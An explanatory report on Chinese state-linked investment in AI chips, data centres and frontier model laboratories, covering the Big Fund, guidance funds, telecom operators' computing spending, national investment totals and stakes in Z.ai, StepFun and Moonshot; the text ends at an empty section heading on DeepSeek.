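# Chinese state funding of AI chips and data centres, and what it does for frontier model laboratories

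## Who the state investors are and what a model laboratory has to pay for

China's government, its state-owned companies and its state banks have put large sums into semiconductors and data centres for more than a decade. Until 2026 they put far less into the companies that develop large AI models. *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, a 2025 study by the Berlin research institute MERICS, found that state support was heaviest in chipmaking, which needs the most capital, and that models and applications received much less direct support. In *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market*, Tng and George (2026) counted more than 140 AI deals with government-linked investors in 2025, compared with fewer than ten a year before 2018. These investors were disproportionately active in semiconductors, while ordinary venture capital firms did most of the software deals.

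The pattern weakened in 2026, when state-linked investors bought into DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company that brought Chinese models to world attention. Yicai's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* reported that registration records from November list two state-owned telecom operators, China Mobile and China Telecom, among the backers of its second funding round.

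A frontier laboratory is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the best available capability. Chinese examples are DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, StepFun, Z.ai (Zhipu) and the model teams inside Alibaba and ByteDance. They all need compute, meaning the processing capacity to train and run models, and the chips and data centres that supply it.

### The supply chain, and where a laboratory buys from it

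The chip supply chain begins with firms that make chipmaking tools and materials, such as NAURA and Piotech. Foundries use those tools to manufacture chips to other companies' designs. SMIC is the leading Chinese foundry and YMTC the leading memory maker, and both grew with state investment, according to Wang's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. Huawei, Cambricon and Moore Threads design AI processors but depend on a foundry to make them. In 2025, according to MERICS, all the Chinese designers were competing for SMIC's limited production lines.

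Servers combine the finished chips with ordinary processors, power supplies and cabling. An eight-chip Nvidia server costs about 38% more than the eight chips alone, according to one estimate cited by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. A data centre houses, powers and cools the servers and links them together. Cloud companies then rent the capacity to model developers.

Most of the independent laboratories for which accounts exist rent computing power from cloud companies. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* reports, from MiniMax's listing documents, that the company owns no training clusters and calls this a "light-asset" strategy. Its suppliers are Chinese and Singaporean cloud firms. Z.ai bought some computing hardware in 2022 and 2023, but by 2025 its five largest suppliers were all cloud providers. State spending on a foundry therefore helps MiniMax only if it leads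 to working chips in a cloud company's data centre, at a price MiniMax can pay.

### What a laboratory pays for

Training a model means repeating simple arithmetic an enormous number of times. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate the cost with a short formula:

chip-hours = total operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600)

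The price of a training run is the number of chip-hours it takes multiplied by the hourly rent for a chip. Suppose training a model takes 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The H800, which Nvidia built for the Chinese market and could sell there until October 2023, peaks at about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At 25% utilisation, meaning that the chip reaches a quarter of its peak speed in practice, one H800 would need about 3.4 million hours, or 385 years. Two thousand would finish in ten weeks, for about $6.7 million at $2 per chip-hour. They would have to exchange partial results throughout, so a laboratory needs them in one tightly linked cluster rather than scattered across the country. A run thirty times larger would take thirty times as long on the same cluster, or need thirty times as many chips to finish in ten weeks.

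That bill covers only the run that produces the released model. Before that run, researchers test ideas at smaller scale, generate training data and train models that they never publish. Denain and Wu put the final runs at 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The MiniMax figure is shaky because about 40% of its training total comes from a single video model whose cost is very uncertain. Without that model, the share drops to roughly 12%. With either figure, most research compute spending goes on work other than the final runs, and that work continues between releases.

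Epoch AI drew a fuller breakdown from the same two companies' listing documents.

| Millions of US dollars | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for research and training | 142 | 183 |
| Compute for serving customers | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 48 | 72 |
| Other | 86 | 48 |
| Total expenses | 314 | 312 |
| Revenue | 53 | 27 |

Compute took up well over half of all spending at both, and revenue covered less than a fifth of it. Serving customers has since become a much larger expense. Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) shows cost of sales rising more than sevenfold in a year, to 702 million yuan, mainly because of computing service fees. Revenue grew fivefold, but research spending was still more than twice revenue. Z.ai listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. By July it was selling new shares, partly to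 pay for research, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI launches US$4 billion Hong Kong shares offering* (2026).

Past generations of AI chips stayed in use for frontier training for roughly four years, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress. Whoever owns the cluster has to recover its cost in about that time and then buy new chips.

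Because clusters mix chips of different makes and ages, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same processing performance. Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million of Nvidia's H200 chips by January 2026, and the Institute for Progress equates that order with the compute of about one laboratory of OpenAI's size. Such counts can mislead if they confuse the compute a company uses with the compute it owns, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) distinguishes. A company that rents all its compute owns none. Counts based only on peak speed can also mislead, because the H800 matches the H100 on that measure but has slower links to other chips.

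A processor also depends on its memory. It has to fetch the model's parameters and intermediate results constantly, and it sits idle if they arrive slowly. High-bandwidth memory, made of stacks of memory chips mounted right beside the processor, is designed to prevent that. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of it and the H200 has 141, which is the main difference between them. China struggles to make this memory in volume, and in 2025 MERICS reported that Huawei had stockpiled it from South Korea before US export controls took effect. Z.ai now serves one of its models entirely from Chinese chips, and this year it has used more than 100,000 such chips to answer users' requests. Its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* names the chips' memory capacity and bandwidth as the main technical constraint.

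### Three tiers of state affiliation

How much of the money in this chain belongs to the state depends on which investors count as part of the state, so it helps to sort investors into three tiers.

The first consists of government budgets and the funds that governments set up and control. The clearest example is the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund, which the central government launched in 2014 to invest in semiconductors. Even this fund has mixed backing. Wang notes that its main backers were the Ministry of Finance and the China Development Bank, a state bank. *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a research brief from SCCEI at Stanford, traces the capital of government venture funds in general to tax revenue, land sales, and contributions from state-owned enterprises and banks.

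The second tier consists of state-owned enterprises and banks that invest on their own account, such as China Mobile. China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom build and run much of the country's public computing network. As telecom operators, all three have commercial reasons to buy servers whatever the government wants. According to Yicai, China Mobile supplied about 7.7% of the money in DeepSeek's second round through a partnership that holds 17.3% of the company, which works out to a stake of about 1.3%.

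The third tier covers mixed companies, and private ones with state shareholders or heavy state support. One is iFlytek, which ChinaTalk describes as partially state-owned and which had the largest share of the Chinese language model market in 2024, according to Z.ai's prospectus. Researchers have to choose a cut-off within this tier between state and private companies. *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* (Cheng, Xu and Yang, 2026) traces the ownership of each venture fund upwards and classifies the fund by whoever ultimately holds more than 25% of its equity or votes. A similar rule for companies would class one with half a dozen small state shareholders as private.

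Huawei does not fit well into any of the three tiers. It presents itself as a private, employee-owned company, so a test based on shareholdings would probably exclude it from all of them. But MERICS calls it the de facto leader of a semiconductor "national team", with access to as much as 70% of SMIC's capacity, and reports that its investment arm often buys into chip companies alongside a fund owned by the city of Shenzhen. The third tier is the least bad fit, on the basis of support rather than ownership. Huawei is big enough that anyone estimating state-linked chip spending should say whether the estimate includes it.

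### How a guidance fund works

Much of the state's equity investment in companies goes through government guidance funds. A government provides a fund's initial capital, and the fund invests in companies, often through other funds. The fund is also meant to attract other investors.

Guidance funds are organised as ordinary venture capital partnerships. Limited partners supply most of the money, and a general partner chooses the companies and manages the holdings, commonly for a fee of 2% plus a fifth of the profits. The general partner may be an institution set up by a government agency, a state-owned investment firm or an outside professional, according to *Chinese Government Guidance Funds*, a report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The limited partners include what Chinese documents call "social capital". CSET found that this money often comes from state-owned enterprises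 and state banks, although many Chinese commentators take the phrase to mean private money. A fund can therefore report that it has attracted outside capital when much of that capital is also public.

The national venture capital guidance fund, which began work on 26 December 2025, has the full chain:

1. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, and the Ministry of Finance set up a national fund company, with central government money as its only capital.
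2. That company seeds three regional funds, for the Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei area, the Yangtze River Delta and the Greater Bay Area around Hong Kong.
3. The regional funds put money into sub-funds, which private venture capital firms typically run. Officials plan more than 600 of them, China Daily (2025) reported, and no regional fund may be the largest investor in any one, so every manager has to find a bigger backer elsewhere.
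4. The sub-funds buy shares in young companies.

Planners want the whole venture capital guidance fund structure to eventually hold ten times the central government's contribution, according to Yicai's *China Launches CNY1 Trillion Venture Capital Guidance Fund to Back Hard Technology*.

The ministries are closer to the choice of company in practice than on paper, where they are three steps removed. Wang, who interviewed investors in China, writes that guidance fund managers are far more hands-on than most Western limited partners. Some require the general partner to clear every decision with them, and some veto deals or pick the companies themselves. Local governments commonly require the company to bring investment back to their area.

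The Big Fund takes stakes in chip companies directly. In January 2025, two ministries created the National AI Industry Investment Fund to invest across the AI supply chain. Part of its capital came from the Big Fund's third phase, so adding the two funds' capital together counts some of the money twice.

The layers also make the headline sizes of these funds a poor guide to what companies receive. The usual national total for guidance funds counts registered capital, which investors have promised but not necessarily paid in, and includes vehicles for public infrastructure. An older assessment, CSET's *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds*, lists among their weaknesses that much of the money they raise is never invested in any project. Tracing the money is possible but laborious. To link over 90% of the investment to particular firms, the study behind the SCCEI brief had to follow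 it from 1,863 government funds through 6,514 intermediate ones.

### Equity, subsidy, loan and purchase contract

A guidance fund provides equity by paying cash for shares. The company has no fixed sum to repay, and the state gains or loses with the other shareholders. However, most Chinese contracts include a redemption clause that can require the company to buy the shares back.

The state gets neither shares nor repayment for a subsidy. Subsidies also tend to spread across a whole industry, whereas an equity investor has to choose firms. The subsidy that matters most to laboratories is the compute voucher, which provincial and city governments use to cover part of a start-up's bill for computing power, typically 20 to 50% according to MERICS. Local governments have had less freedom to hand out subsidies since an amendment to the Budget Law took effect in 2015. Cheng and colleagues found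 that the cities that had relied most on subsidies turned more to venture investment afterwards. Hunan's finance department said at the time that equity investment and similar tools were replacing "unconditional government subsidies".

A laboratory has to repay a loan with interest whether or not its model succeeds, and banks prefer borrowers with buildings or machines to pledge as collateral. A young laboratory that rents its compute has few of either. Listing on a stock exchange seems to have made borrowing easier for Z.ai, whose bank loans, all unsecured, rose from 690 million yuan to 2.2 billion in the first half of 2026. Such loans count as state-affiliated funding only if the lender is a state bank.

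Under a purchase contract, a public body pays a laboratory for a service, and the laboratory bears the cost of delivering it. Z.ai long depended on such customers. In the first nine months of 2025, telecom companies and other public-sector clients provided 43% of its revenue from models installed on customers' own machines. ChinaTalk identifies Z.ai's second-largest customer that year as almost certainly a regional branch of China Telecom. Models installed on customers' machines fell from 85% of Z.ai's total revenue in the first half of 2025 to 13.5% a year later, as developers around the world began paying to use its models online.

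## How much state-linked money goes into chips and data centres

The national totals Chinese officials announce for AI infrastructure mix public and private money, so an estimate of the state's share has to start with individual funding sources. State money for chips comes mainly through funds that buy shares in semiconductor companies. The best-documented source for data centres is the investment budgets of the three state telecom operators.

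### The Big Fund

The central government raised 138.7 billion yuan for the Big Fund in 2014, 204.1 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024 (Lim, 2024, *China is ‘doubling down’ on local chip development*). The total is 686.8 billion yuan, or about $100 billion at the mid-2026 rate of roughly 6.8 yuan to the dollar. The third phase accounts for half of this, and Lim compares its size to that of the US CHIPS Act, which has $53 billion of incentives for chip companies. The comparison is loose because the Big Fund buys shares that it can later sell.

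The Ministry of Finance holds the largest stake in the third phase. The other contributors are state-owned banks and investment firms linked to local governments. The 344 billion yuan therefore already includes some local government spending on chips, and adding a separate estimate for provinces and cities would count that part twice unless it is subtracted first.

The first two phases invested across the supply chain, with an emphasis on factories. According to TrendForce's *China's Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026), which draws on Chinese business media, the first phase invested in 23 companies, including the foundries SMIC and Huahong, the toolmaker NAURA, the memory maker YMTC and the chip-design software supplier Empyrean. The average investment was about 6 billion yuan per company if the phase spent its full capital. The second phase's largest single investment was about 10.7 billion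 yuan in SMIC.

Both phases also hold shares in YMTC, 11.97% and 11.38% respectively. Their combined 23.35% is just below the 25% threshold that Cheng and colleagues use, so under a similar rule the Big Fund's stake alone would not make YMTC a state company. The second phase owns about 8.73% of CXMT, another memory maker. Both companies are now turning to the capital markets, which should make it easier for the Big Fund to sell shares and reinvest the proceeds. If it does, its total investments could exceed the money the state put in.

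The third phase has moved away from factories for older types of chip. TrendForce describes three areas of investment, each with its own manager or investment arm:

- **Packaging and chip designs.** Packaging encloses finished chips and connects them to each other, and advanced forms can combine several small chips into one processor. This area has moved slowly, with two disclosed deals. In one of them the fund paid 300 million yuan for 31.58% of a company that owns designs for image and display processing.
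- **Equipment and materials.** This has been the busiest area. The fund put 450 million yuan into Tuojing Jianke, a spin-off from the toolmaker Piotech. It makes machines for bonding and stacking chips, a step in producing high-bandwidth memory.
- **AI computing chips.** The fund has backed YunSilicon, which makes chips that link processors at high speed, TsingMicro, which combines memory and processing on one chip, and a developer of general-purpose AI accelerators. TrendForce's list of key investments includes neither Huawei nor Cambricon.

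The two amounts that TrendForce gives for the third phase add up to 750 million yuan, about 0.2% of its 344 billion yuan in registered capital. The fund has invested more than that, because it also made deals whose amounts TrendForce does not give. But treating the registered capital as money that chip companies received in 2024 would still be a large error.

Money that a fund has paid out may also produce nothing. Hongxin, a Wuhan foundry backed by the city government, began construction in 2018 and closed in 2021 without making any chips for sale, according to Lim. In 2022 the country's corruption watchdog announced investigations into the head of the Big Fund and the chief executive of the company that managed its investments.

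### Newer national funds and state shareholders

The National AI Industry Investment Fund has 60 billion yuan, or $8.2 billion at the exchange rate of early 2025. Cao reports in *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects* that the fund will invest in computing power, algorithms, data and applications. An official who oversees the fund singled out embodied AI, which means systems, such as robots, that act in the physical world. So only part of the money will go to chips and data centres, and the ministries have not fixed a share for them in the plans Cao describes.

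The Big Fund's third phase supplied some of the AI fund's capital, so the two together hold between 344 and 404 billion yuan, depending on how much the third phase supplied. The AI fund's other partner is Guozhi Investment, the state-backed company that manages it.

The central government has committed 100 billion yuan to the national venture capital guidance fund. It hopes to raise the other 900 billion of the fund's 1 trillion yuan target from other sources, some of them private. The fund backs young technology companies in general, so nobody can yet say how much of even the first 100 billion will reach AI hardware.

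Some state bodies own shares in chip designers directly. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research institution, holds 15.6% of Cambricon, according to WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*. The stake is a poor guide to how much the state paid, because Cambricon is publicly traded and its shares can rise in value many times over without any new state money. A count of state shareholdings would miss Huawei, because the same source lists a trade-union committee as the owner of 99.5% of the company.

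### Who builds at the computing hubs

The national plan for data centres is called "East Data, West Computing". Most demand for computing is in the crowded east, while the west and north have more land, wind and sunshine. The plan encourages companies to process data there and send the results back over fast links. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) describes eight hubs, ten data-centre clusters and three zones that coordinate computing with electricity supply. More than 70 transmission routes connect the hubs with the main regions of demand.

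Private companies have put a lot of money into this state plan. In Inner Mongolia, renewable electricity costs about 0.35 yuan (5 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, and the climate allows natural cooling for nearly ten months of the year. By mid-2026, 20 of China's 30 leading private computing companies had set up there, with combined investment of more than 200 billion yuan. Xinhua does not separate money spent from money promised. Even so, not everything built at a national hub can be counted as state spending.

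Local government spending is the largest gap in the figures. Local governments contribute to the Big Fund, back individual factories and pay part of some start-ups' computing bills through vouchers, but none of the national totals for computing investment shows this spending separately. An estimate that leaves it out will be too low, although a data centre that a city promotes may belong to a telecom operator or a private company rather than to the city.

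### What the state telecom operators spend

China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom publish accounts, so their spending is easier to follow than the funds'. The table shows their capital expenditure for 2026.

| Billions of yuan | China Mobile | China Telecom | China Unicom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned capital expenditure, 2026 | 136.6 | 73.0 | – |
| Of which computing | 37.8 | about 25.6 | – |
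| Actual capital expenditure, January–June 2026 | 61.0 | 32.4 | 24.1 |
| Of which computing | 15.6 | about 16 | about 8.9 |

Dolphin Research is the source for China Mobile's plan. For China Telecom, Caixin's *China Telecom to Boost AI Spending Amid Capex Cut and Slowing Growth* (2026) gives total capital spending and the share for computing, 35%, which puts computing at 25.6 billion yuan.

The half-year figures come from 李 (2026), *三大运营商谋篇“词元经济”*, a survey of the three companies' interim reports. China Telecom's computing investment for that period is estimated from two changes: it grew by 97%, and its share of capital expenditure rose by 24.6 percentage points. If total capital expenditure was about the same in both half-years, computing's share rose from roughly 25% to 50%, which puts the investment at about 16 billion yuan.

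Together the three companies spent about 41 billion yuan on computing in six months, 35% of their capital expenditure. Citi expects the share to be about 37% for the whole year, according to 东方财富网's *花旗：维持三大中资电讯股“买入”评级 明年算力基建建设料重回焦点* (2026).

The two published plans give a full-year estimate of about 81 billion yuan if China Unicom's second half matches its first. Applying Citi's percentage to the three companies' likely total expenditure gives about 95 billion yuan, for a range of $12–14 billion. The upper end looks more likely because China Mobile added to its computing budget during the year, according to 东方财富网's *三大运营商上半年通信业务承压 资本开支向算力倾斜* (2026).

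Much of this growth replaces other spending. China Mobile invested 180–190 billion yuan a year when it was building its 5G network, and 164 billion in 2024, according to The Standard's *China Mobile rings in 1384b yuan profit*. Its investment fell to 150.9 billion in 2025, and the plan for 2026 is lower. In the first half of this year the company increased computing investment by 6.5 billion yuan and cut investment in its communications network by 4.1 billion.

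China Mobile also pays for its investment out of its own business. Its *2025 Annual Results* show free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, of 82 billion yuan. A state-owned parent holds about 68.67% of the company's shares, so the investment counts as state-affiliated, but it needs no transfer from the government budget. The company also sells what it builds as AI computing services, and revenue from these more than doubled to 5.3 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, according to its *2026 Interim Results*.

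Spending should rise sharply in 2027. *China Mobile's US$75 billion 2027 procurement plan signals a seismic shift* (Li, 2026) reports planned procurement of more than 500 billion yuan, including over 100 billion for AI computing infrastructure. The total is more than three times the company's capital expenditure in 2025, so it must include much besides lasting assets. The relevant figure is the 100 billion, which is more than two and a half times China Mobile's initial computing budget for 2026. Citi expects the three operators to devote about 60% of their capital expenditure to AI infrastructure next year, which would be roughly 150 billion yuan if their total capital expenditure stays near this year's level.

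### Three national totals that do not match

*China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (Bloomberg Law, June 2026) reported that China was preparing to spend around 2 trillion yuan on data centres over five years. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, was drafting the plan with other agencies. State companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of the data centres, and domestic companies would supply at least 80% of the chips.

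*China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026), by the research firm Trivium China, traces the USD 295 billion figure back 18 months to January 2025, when three government agencies issued guidelines on data infrastructure. At the launch, officials projected that the work would lead to total investment of around 2 trillion yuan over five years.

The 2025 figure and the one Bloomberg reported are both 2 trillion yuan, but they may describe different things. The 2025 figure was a forecast of total investment from all sources, while Bloomberg reported on a draft plan for a network that state companies would mostly run. The reported domestic-chip requirement would be a significant policy even if the total were not new. But Trivium's account of the figure's history makes it less likely that Beijing found 2 trillion yuan of new public money in the summer of 2026.

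On 31 July the planning agency gave a figure twice as large. Its spokesperson, Jiang Yi, said that computing networks would probably receive 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment between 2026 and 2030 (Xinhua, *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan*, 2026). Jiang added that this development relied mainly on investment by enterprises and would leave enormous room for private capital. The 4 trillion yuan is therefore not a government budget, but the state's share cannot be worked out from the statement because "enterprises" includes state-owned ones.

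A third total, from September, comes from the industry ministry's five-year plan for the communications sector, which projects cumulative investment of 3.8 trillion yuan in information infrastructure by the end of 2030, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). This is less than the planning agency's figure for computing alone, even though information infrastructure normally includes mobile and fibre networks as well. The ministry may be counting only the companies it regulates, or the two bodies may define a computing network differently. Either way, the September total is not a revision of the July one, and adding them would count many of the same data centres twice.

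The operators' accounts provide a rough check on the 4 trillion yuan, which would average 800 billion a year. The three state telecom companies' computing investment in 2026, at 81–95 billion, is between a tenth and an eighth of that. Next year's increase would raise their share to only about a fifth. Unless the operators' spending rises much further towards 2030, private technology companies, other state enterprises and local governments would have to supply the rest.

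### The comparison with American spending

Analysts often compare these totals with the capital expenditure of the American hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies. Trivium puts that at $760 billion for 2026. The conversion is simple:

4 trillion yuan ÷ 5 years = 800 billion yuan a year, or about $118 billion

2 trillion yuan ÷ 5 years = 400 billion yuan a year, or about $59 billion

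By these figures, the American companies spend more than six times the larger Chinese total and almost thirteen times the smaller one. Trivium, which used the 2 trillion figure, dismissed it as "peanuts".

The gap is real, but the ratios are approximate. The American number is what a few companies expect to spend in one year, after a period of very fast growth. The Chinese numbers are five-year projections, and dividing them evenly by year probably overstates spending in the first years and understates it in the last. Capital expenditure also includes all the long-lived assets a company buys, in any country. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that American hyperscalers quite often build AI data centres abroad. Part of the $760 billion therefore pays for buildings and machines outside the United States, or for assets that have little to do with AI.

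Comparing the two totals is a fair but rough way to compare investment in the two countries. It does not measure how much the Chinese state contributes, because many of the enterprises behind the 4 trillion yuan are private, as are the American companies.

A narrower estimate counts only the state-linked money whose size is known. If the Big Fund's third phase invests all 344 billion yuan evenly over five years, the usual interval between phases, it will invest about 69 billion a year. Adding the telecom operators' 81–95 billion gives a 2026 total of 150–164 billion yuan ($22–24 billion), about 3% of the hyperscalers' spending.

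This estimate is too high in one respect, because the Big Fund supports all kinds of semiconductors and may never invest its full capital. It is too low in others, because it omits local governments, loans from state banks and other state-owned companies. It also adds together spending at different stages of production. If the Big Fund helps pay for a chip factory and China Mobile then buys the factory's chips, China Mobile's payment helps recover the cost of the factory. The total therefore measures how much state-linked money moves through the industry, which is more than the value of the computers produced.

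Even if omissions meant that actual state-linked spending was five times the estimate, it would still be only about 15% of the American figure.

### How much computing capacity China has

Capacity statistics can be compiled without knowing who paid, but they have other problems. China's "intelligent computing" (AI) capacity reached 2,185 EFLOPS at the end of June 2026, up 177% in a year, according to the official count in China Daily. One EFLOPS is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations per second. The industry ministry plans to reach 9,800 EFLOPS by the end of 2030, which would require growth of about 40% a year, far slower than the official rate for the past year.

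Converting the total into Nvidia H100s allows comparison with foreign estimates. An H100 peaks at about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so 2,185 EFLOPS at that precision equals about 2.2 million H100s. But chips run faster with less precise numbers, and an H100 is about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. If the official total used 8-bit speeds, it would equal only about 1.1 million H100s. China Mobile specifies 16 bits for its own capacity, but the national figure usually appears without a stated precision.

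Official counts can be too high for other reasons. They add up chips' theoretical peak speeds, so an old or idle processor counts at its full rated speed. They may also count the same machine twice. China Mobile reported 112.7 EFLOPS in June 2026, including capacity it rents as well as capacity it built, according to a footnote. If the owner of a rented cluster also reports it, a simple national sum counts it twice. It is unclear whether the ministry removes such overlaps.

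The 177% growth in the national total deserves particular caution. China Mobile's capacity rose by 22% in the first half of 2026, from 92.5 EFLOPS, and China Telecom's rose by 30% in 2025, to 46 EFLOPS, so the national growth must have come largely from other owners or from better counting. There is some support for better counting, because the ministry announced in September that it had only just achieved coordinated national monitoring of computing power. Data centres that were already running in 2025 may have entered the statistics for the first time.

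The state operators China Mobile and China Telecom together account for only about 7% of China's official total AI capacity, even with China Mobile's rented machines included. But they may operate most of a future public network, as Bloomberg reported.

Foreign researchers work from chip sales, production and customs records instead. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, including smuggled chips and computers abroad that Chinese companies use over the internet. The official total of 2.2 million, on a 16-bit basis, falls within that range, so it may not be wildly inflated. But the agreement could be partly luck, because double counting raises the official figure and any unreported smuggled chips lower it.

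Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 10% of the AI compute produced since 2022 ended up in China, including chips that China made itself, and 72% in the United States. ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million H100-equivalents is 14% of the 20 million it cites for the whole world, but the 2.8 million includes machines outside China. The two shares are compatible if Chinese companies do a substantial part of their computing abroad.

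*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives older figures of 15% for China and 75% for the United States, but these cover only the large systems in one dataset. Federal Reserve staff (2026), using similar data, advised treating the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because much of China's computing infrastructure is hard to observe.

State spending also can't explain all of China's AI compute, because some of it is smuggled or rented abroad. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, judges that these two sources probably supply almost half. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling alone is 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

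Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company with close ties to China, bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese customers. That is about 31 billion yuan, not far below the 37.8 billion that the state operator China Mobile planned to spend on computing in all of 2026. Chinese infrastructure plans do not include spending of this kind.

### Amounts, payers and status

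The rows below overlap and have no meaningful sum. The telecom operators' investment, for example, is part of the 4 trillion yuan.

| Instrument or plan | Amount in yuan | Period | Who pays | Committed or spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Fund, first phase | 138.7 billion | From 2014 | Mainly the Ministry of Finance and China Development Bank | Raised, with investments in 23 companies |
| Big Fund, second phase | 204.1 billion | From 2019 | State investors | Raised; amount invested unclear |
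| Big Fund, third phase | 344 billion | From 2024 | Ministry of Finance, state banks, local government investment firms | Committed; investment under way |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 60 billion | From January 2025 | Big Fund's third phase and Guozhi Investment | Committed; partly included in the row above |
| National venture capital guidance fund | 100 billion, with a target of 1 trillion | From December 2025 | Central government; other investors for the rest | Committed; the larger sum is a target |
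| Telecom operators' computing investment | About 41 billion | January–June 2026 | The three companies, from their own business | Spent; partly estimated |
| Telecom operators' computing investment | 81–95 billion | Full year 2026 | The three companies | Estimate from plans and first-half spending |
| China Mobile's AI computing plan | More than 100 billion | 2027 | China Mobile | Planned |
| National data-centre plan | About 2 trillion | Five years | Division between state and private money unclear | Draft plan; earlier a projection |
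| Computing networks | 4 trillion | 2026–2030 | Mainly enterprises, state-owned and private | Projection |
| Information infrastructure | 3.8 trillion | To the end of 2030 | No published division | Planned; overlaps with computing networks |

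## How much state-linked money goes into model laboratories

State investors own shares in at least four of the five independent laboratories: Z.ai, StepFun, Moonshot and DeepSeek. How much they invested is harder to establish, because press reports on funding rounds usually give the total and list the investors but leave out what each one paid. DeepSeek is the exception, because the registration records of its second round give every investor's exact share. This count excludes the model teams inside Alibaba and ByteDance, because their parent companies fund them and nobody can buy a stake in the team alone.

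### Z.ai

Local governments were investing in Z.ai well before any state investor put money into DeepSeek. In July 2025 two Shanghai investors, Pudong Venture Capital Group and Zhangjiang Group, invested 1 billion yuan ($140 million) in Z.ai, according to DealStreetAsia's *Zhipu AI raises $140m from Shanghai state funds ahead of IPO* (2025). Pudong Venture Capital invests on behalf of a district government, so it belongs to the first tier of state affiliation. Zhangjiang Group is a state-owned company that develops a science park, so it belongs to the second tier, alongside China Mobile.

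The Shanghai investment may be only part of the state money Z.ai raised in 2025. Chen, in *Zhipu makes AI products using LLMs*, puts the company's fundraising that year at 2 billion yuan, mostly from government sources. State investors supplied between 1 and 2 billion yuan if Chen's total includes the Shanghai money, or between 2 and 3 billion if it was compiled before the Shanghai deal.

Z.ai raised about $1.15 billion, or roughly 8.3 billion yuan, before its stock-market listing, according to saranormous's English translation of its prospectus. The state's known contribution was therefore between an eighth and a little over a third of the total. Any state money from before 2025 would raise that share. The private backers include the delivery company Meituan, with 4.27%, and the payments company Ant Group. The largest holding at the time of listing, 20.82%, was in the name of Z.ai's chairman,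 Liu Debing, according to etnet's *Company Information*.

### StepFun

StepFun, founded in Shanghai in 2023, has the most local government investors of any laboratory for which a list exists. It raised more than 5 billion yuan (about $719 million) in January 2026. TechNode (2026) names seven new investors, and six of them belong to the state in one way or another:

- **First tier.** A fund of Shanghai State-owned Capital Investment, which manages money for the city; Pudong Venture Capital, which had backed Z.ai six months earlier; Xuhui Capital, from another Shanghai district; and the Liangxi Fund, from a district of the nearby city of Wuxi.
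- **Second tier.** China Life Private Equity, an arm of the state insurer, and Xiamen ITG, a trading group owned by the city of Xiamen.

The seventh, the electronics manufacturer Huaqin, is private. Three existing shareholders, Tencent and the venture firms Qiming and 5Y Capital, also invested. The city had already backed StepFun through Shanghai State-owned Capital Investment, which took part in the company's previous round in December 2024, according to KrASIA.

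Lv (2026), in *Chinese AI Firm Stepfun Raises USD719 Mln for Model Development*, also lists several state-owned institutions but does not give how much of the 5 billion yuan each contributed. If the ten contributions were equal, the state's share would be 3 billion yuan. But a city fund and a district fund probably did not pay the same amount, so the true figure could be much higher or lower.

### Moonshot and MiniMax

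Until this year, Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi chatbot, had mostly private shareholders, including Alibaba, Tencent and the social media platform Xiaohongshu. In May, *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups* (Cheng, 2026) reported that three state-linked investors had joined them: the Beijing AI Industry Investment Fund, a fund under the state-owned Shanghai Guosheng Group, and China Mobile. The two funds belong in the first tier. Meituan's venture arm led the funding round, so a private investor set the terms.

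Cheng puts Moonshot's total fundraising since the start of 2026 at more than $3.9 billion (about 26.5 billion yuan) but does not say how much came from the state. Lazarus (2026), in *DeepSeek and China’s AI boom are increasingly powered by state money*, argues that state-backed capital anchors some of the biggest AI deals, and cites the January rounds of Moonshot and StepFun. StepFun's list of investors supports this, but the case for Moonshot is weaker, given who led its latest round.

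Besides cash, a partnership with China Mobile might bring Moonshot more stable computing resources and put Kimi into telecom services, Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, told China Daily. He was describing a possibility, not a signed contract.

The sums below exclude MiniMax because the size of any state contribution is unknown. Its shares trade in Hong Kong, and the company had a market value of $17.7 billion in mid-June (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*). A state fund can therefore become a shareholder by buying shares from other investors, which would give MiniMax no money.

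### DeepSeek's first round

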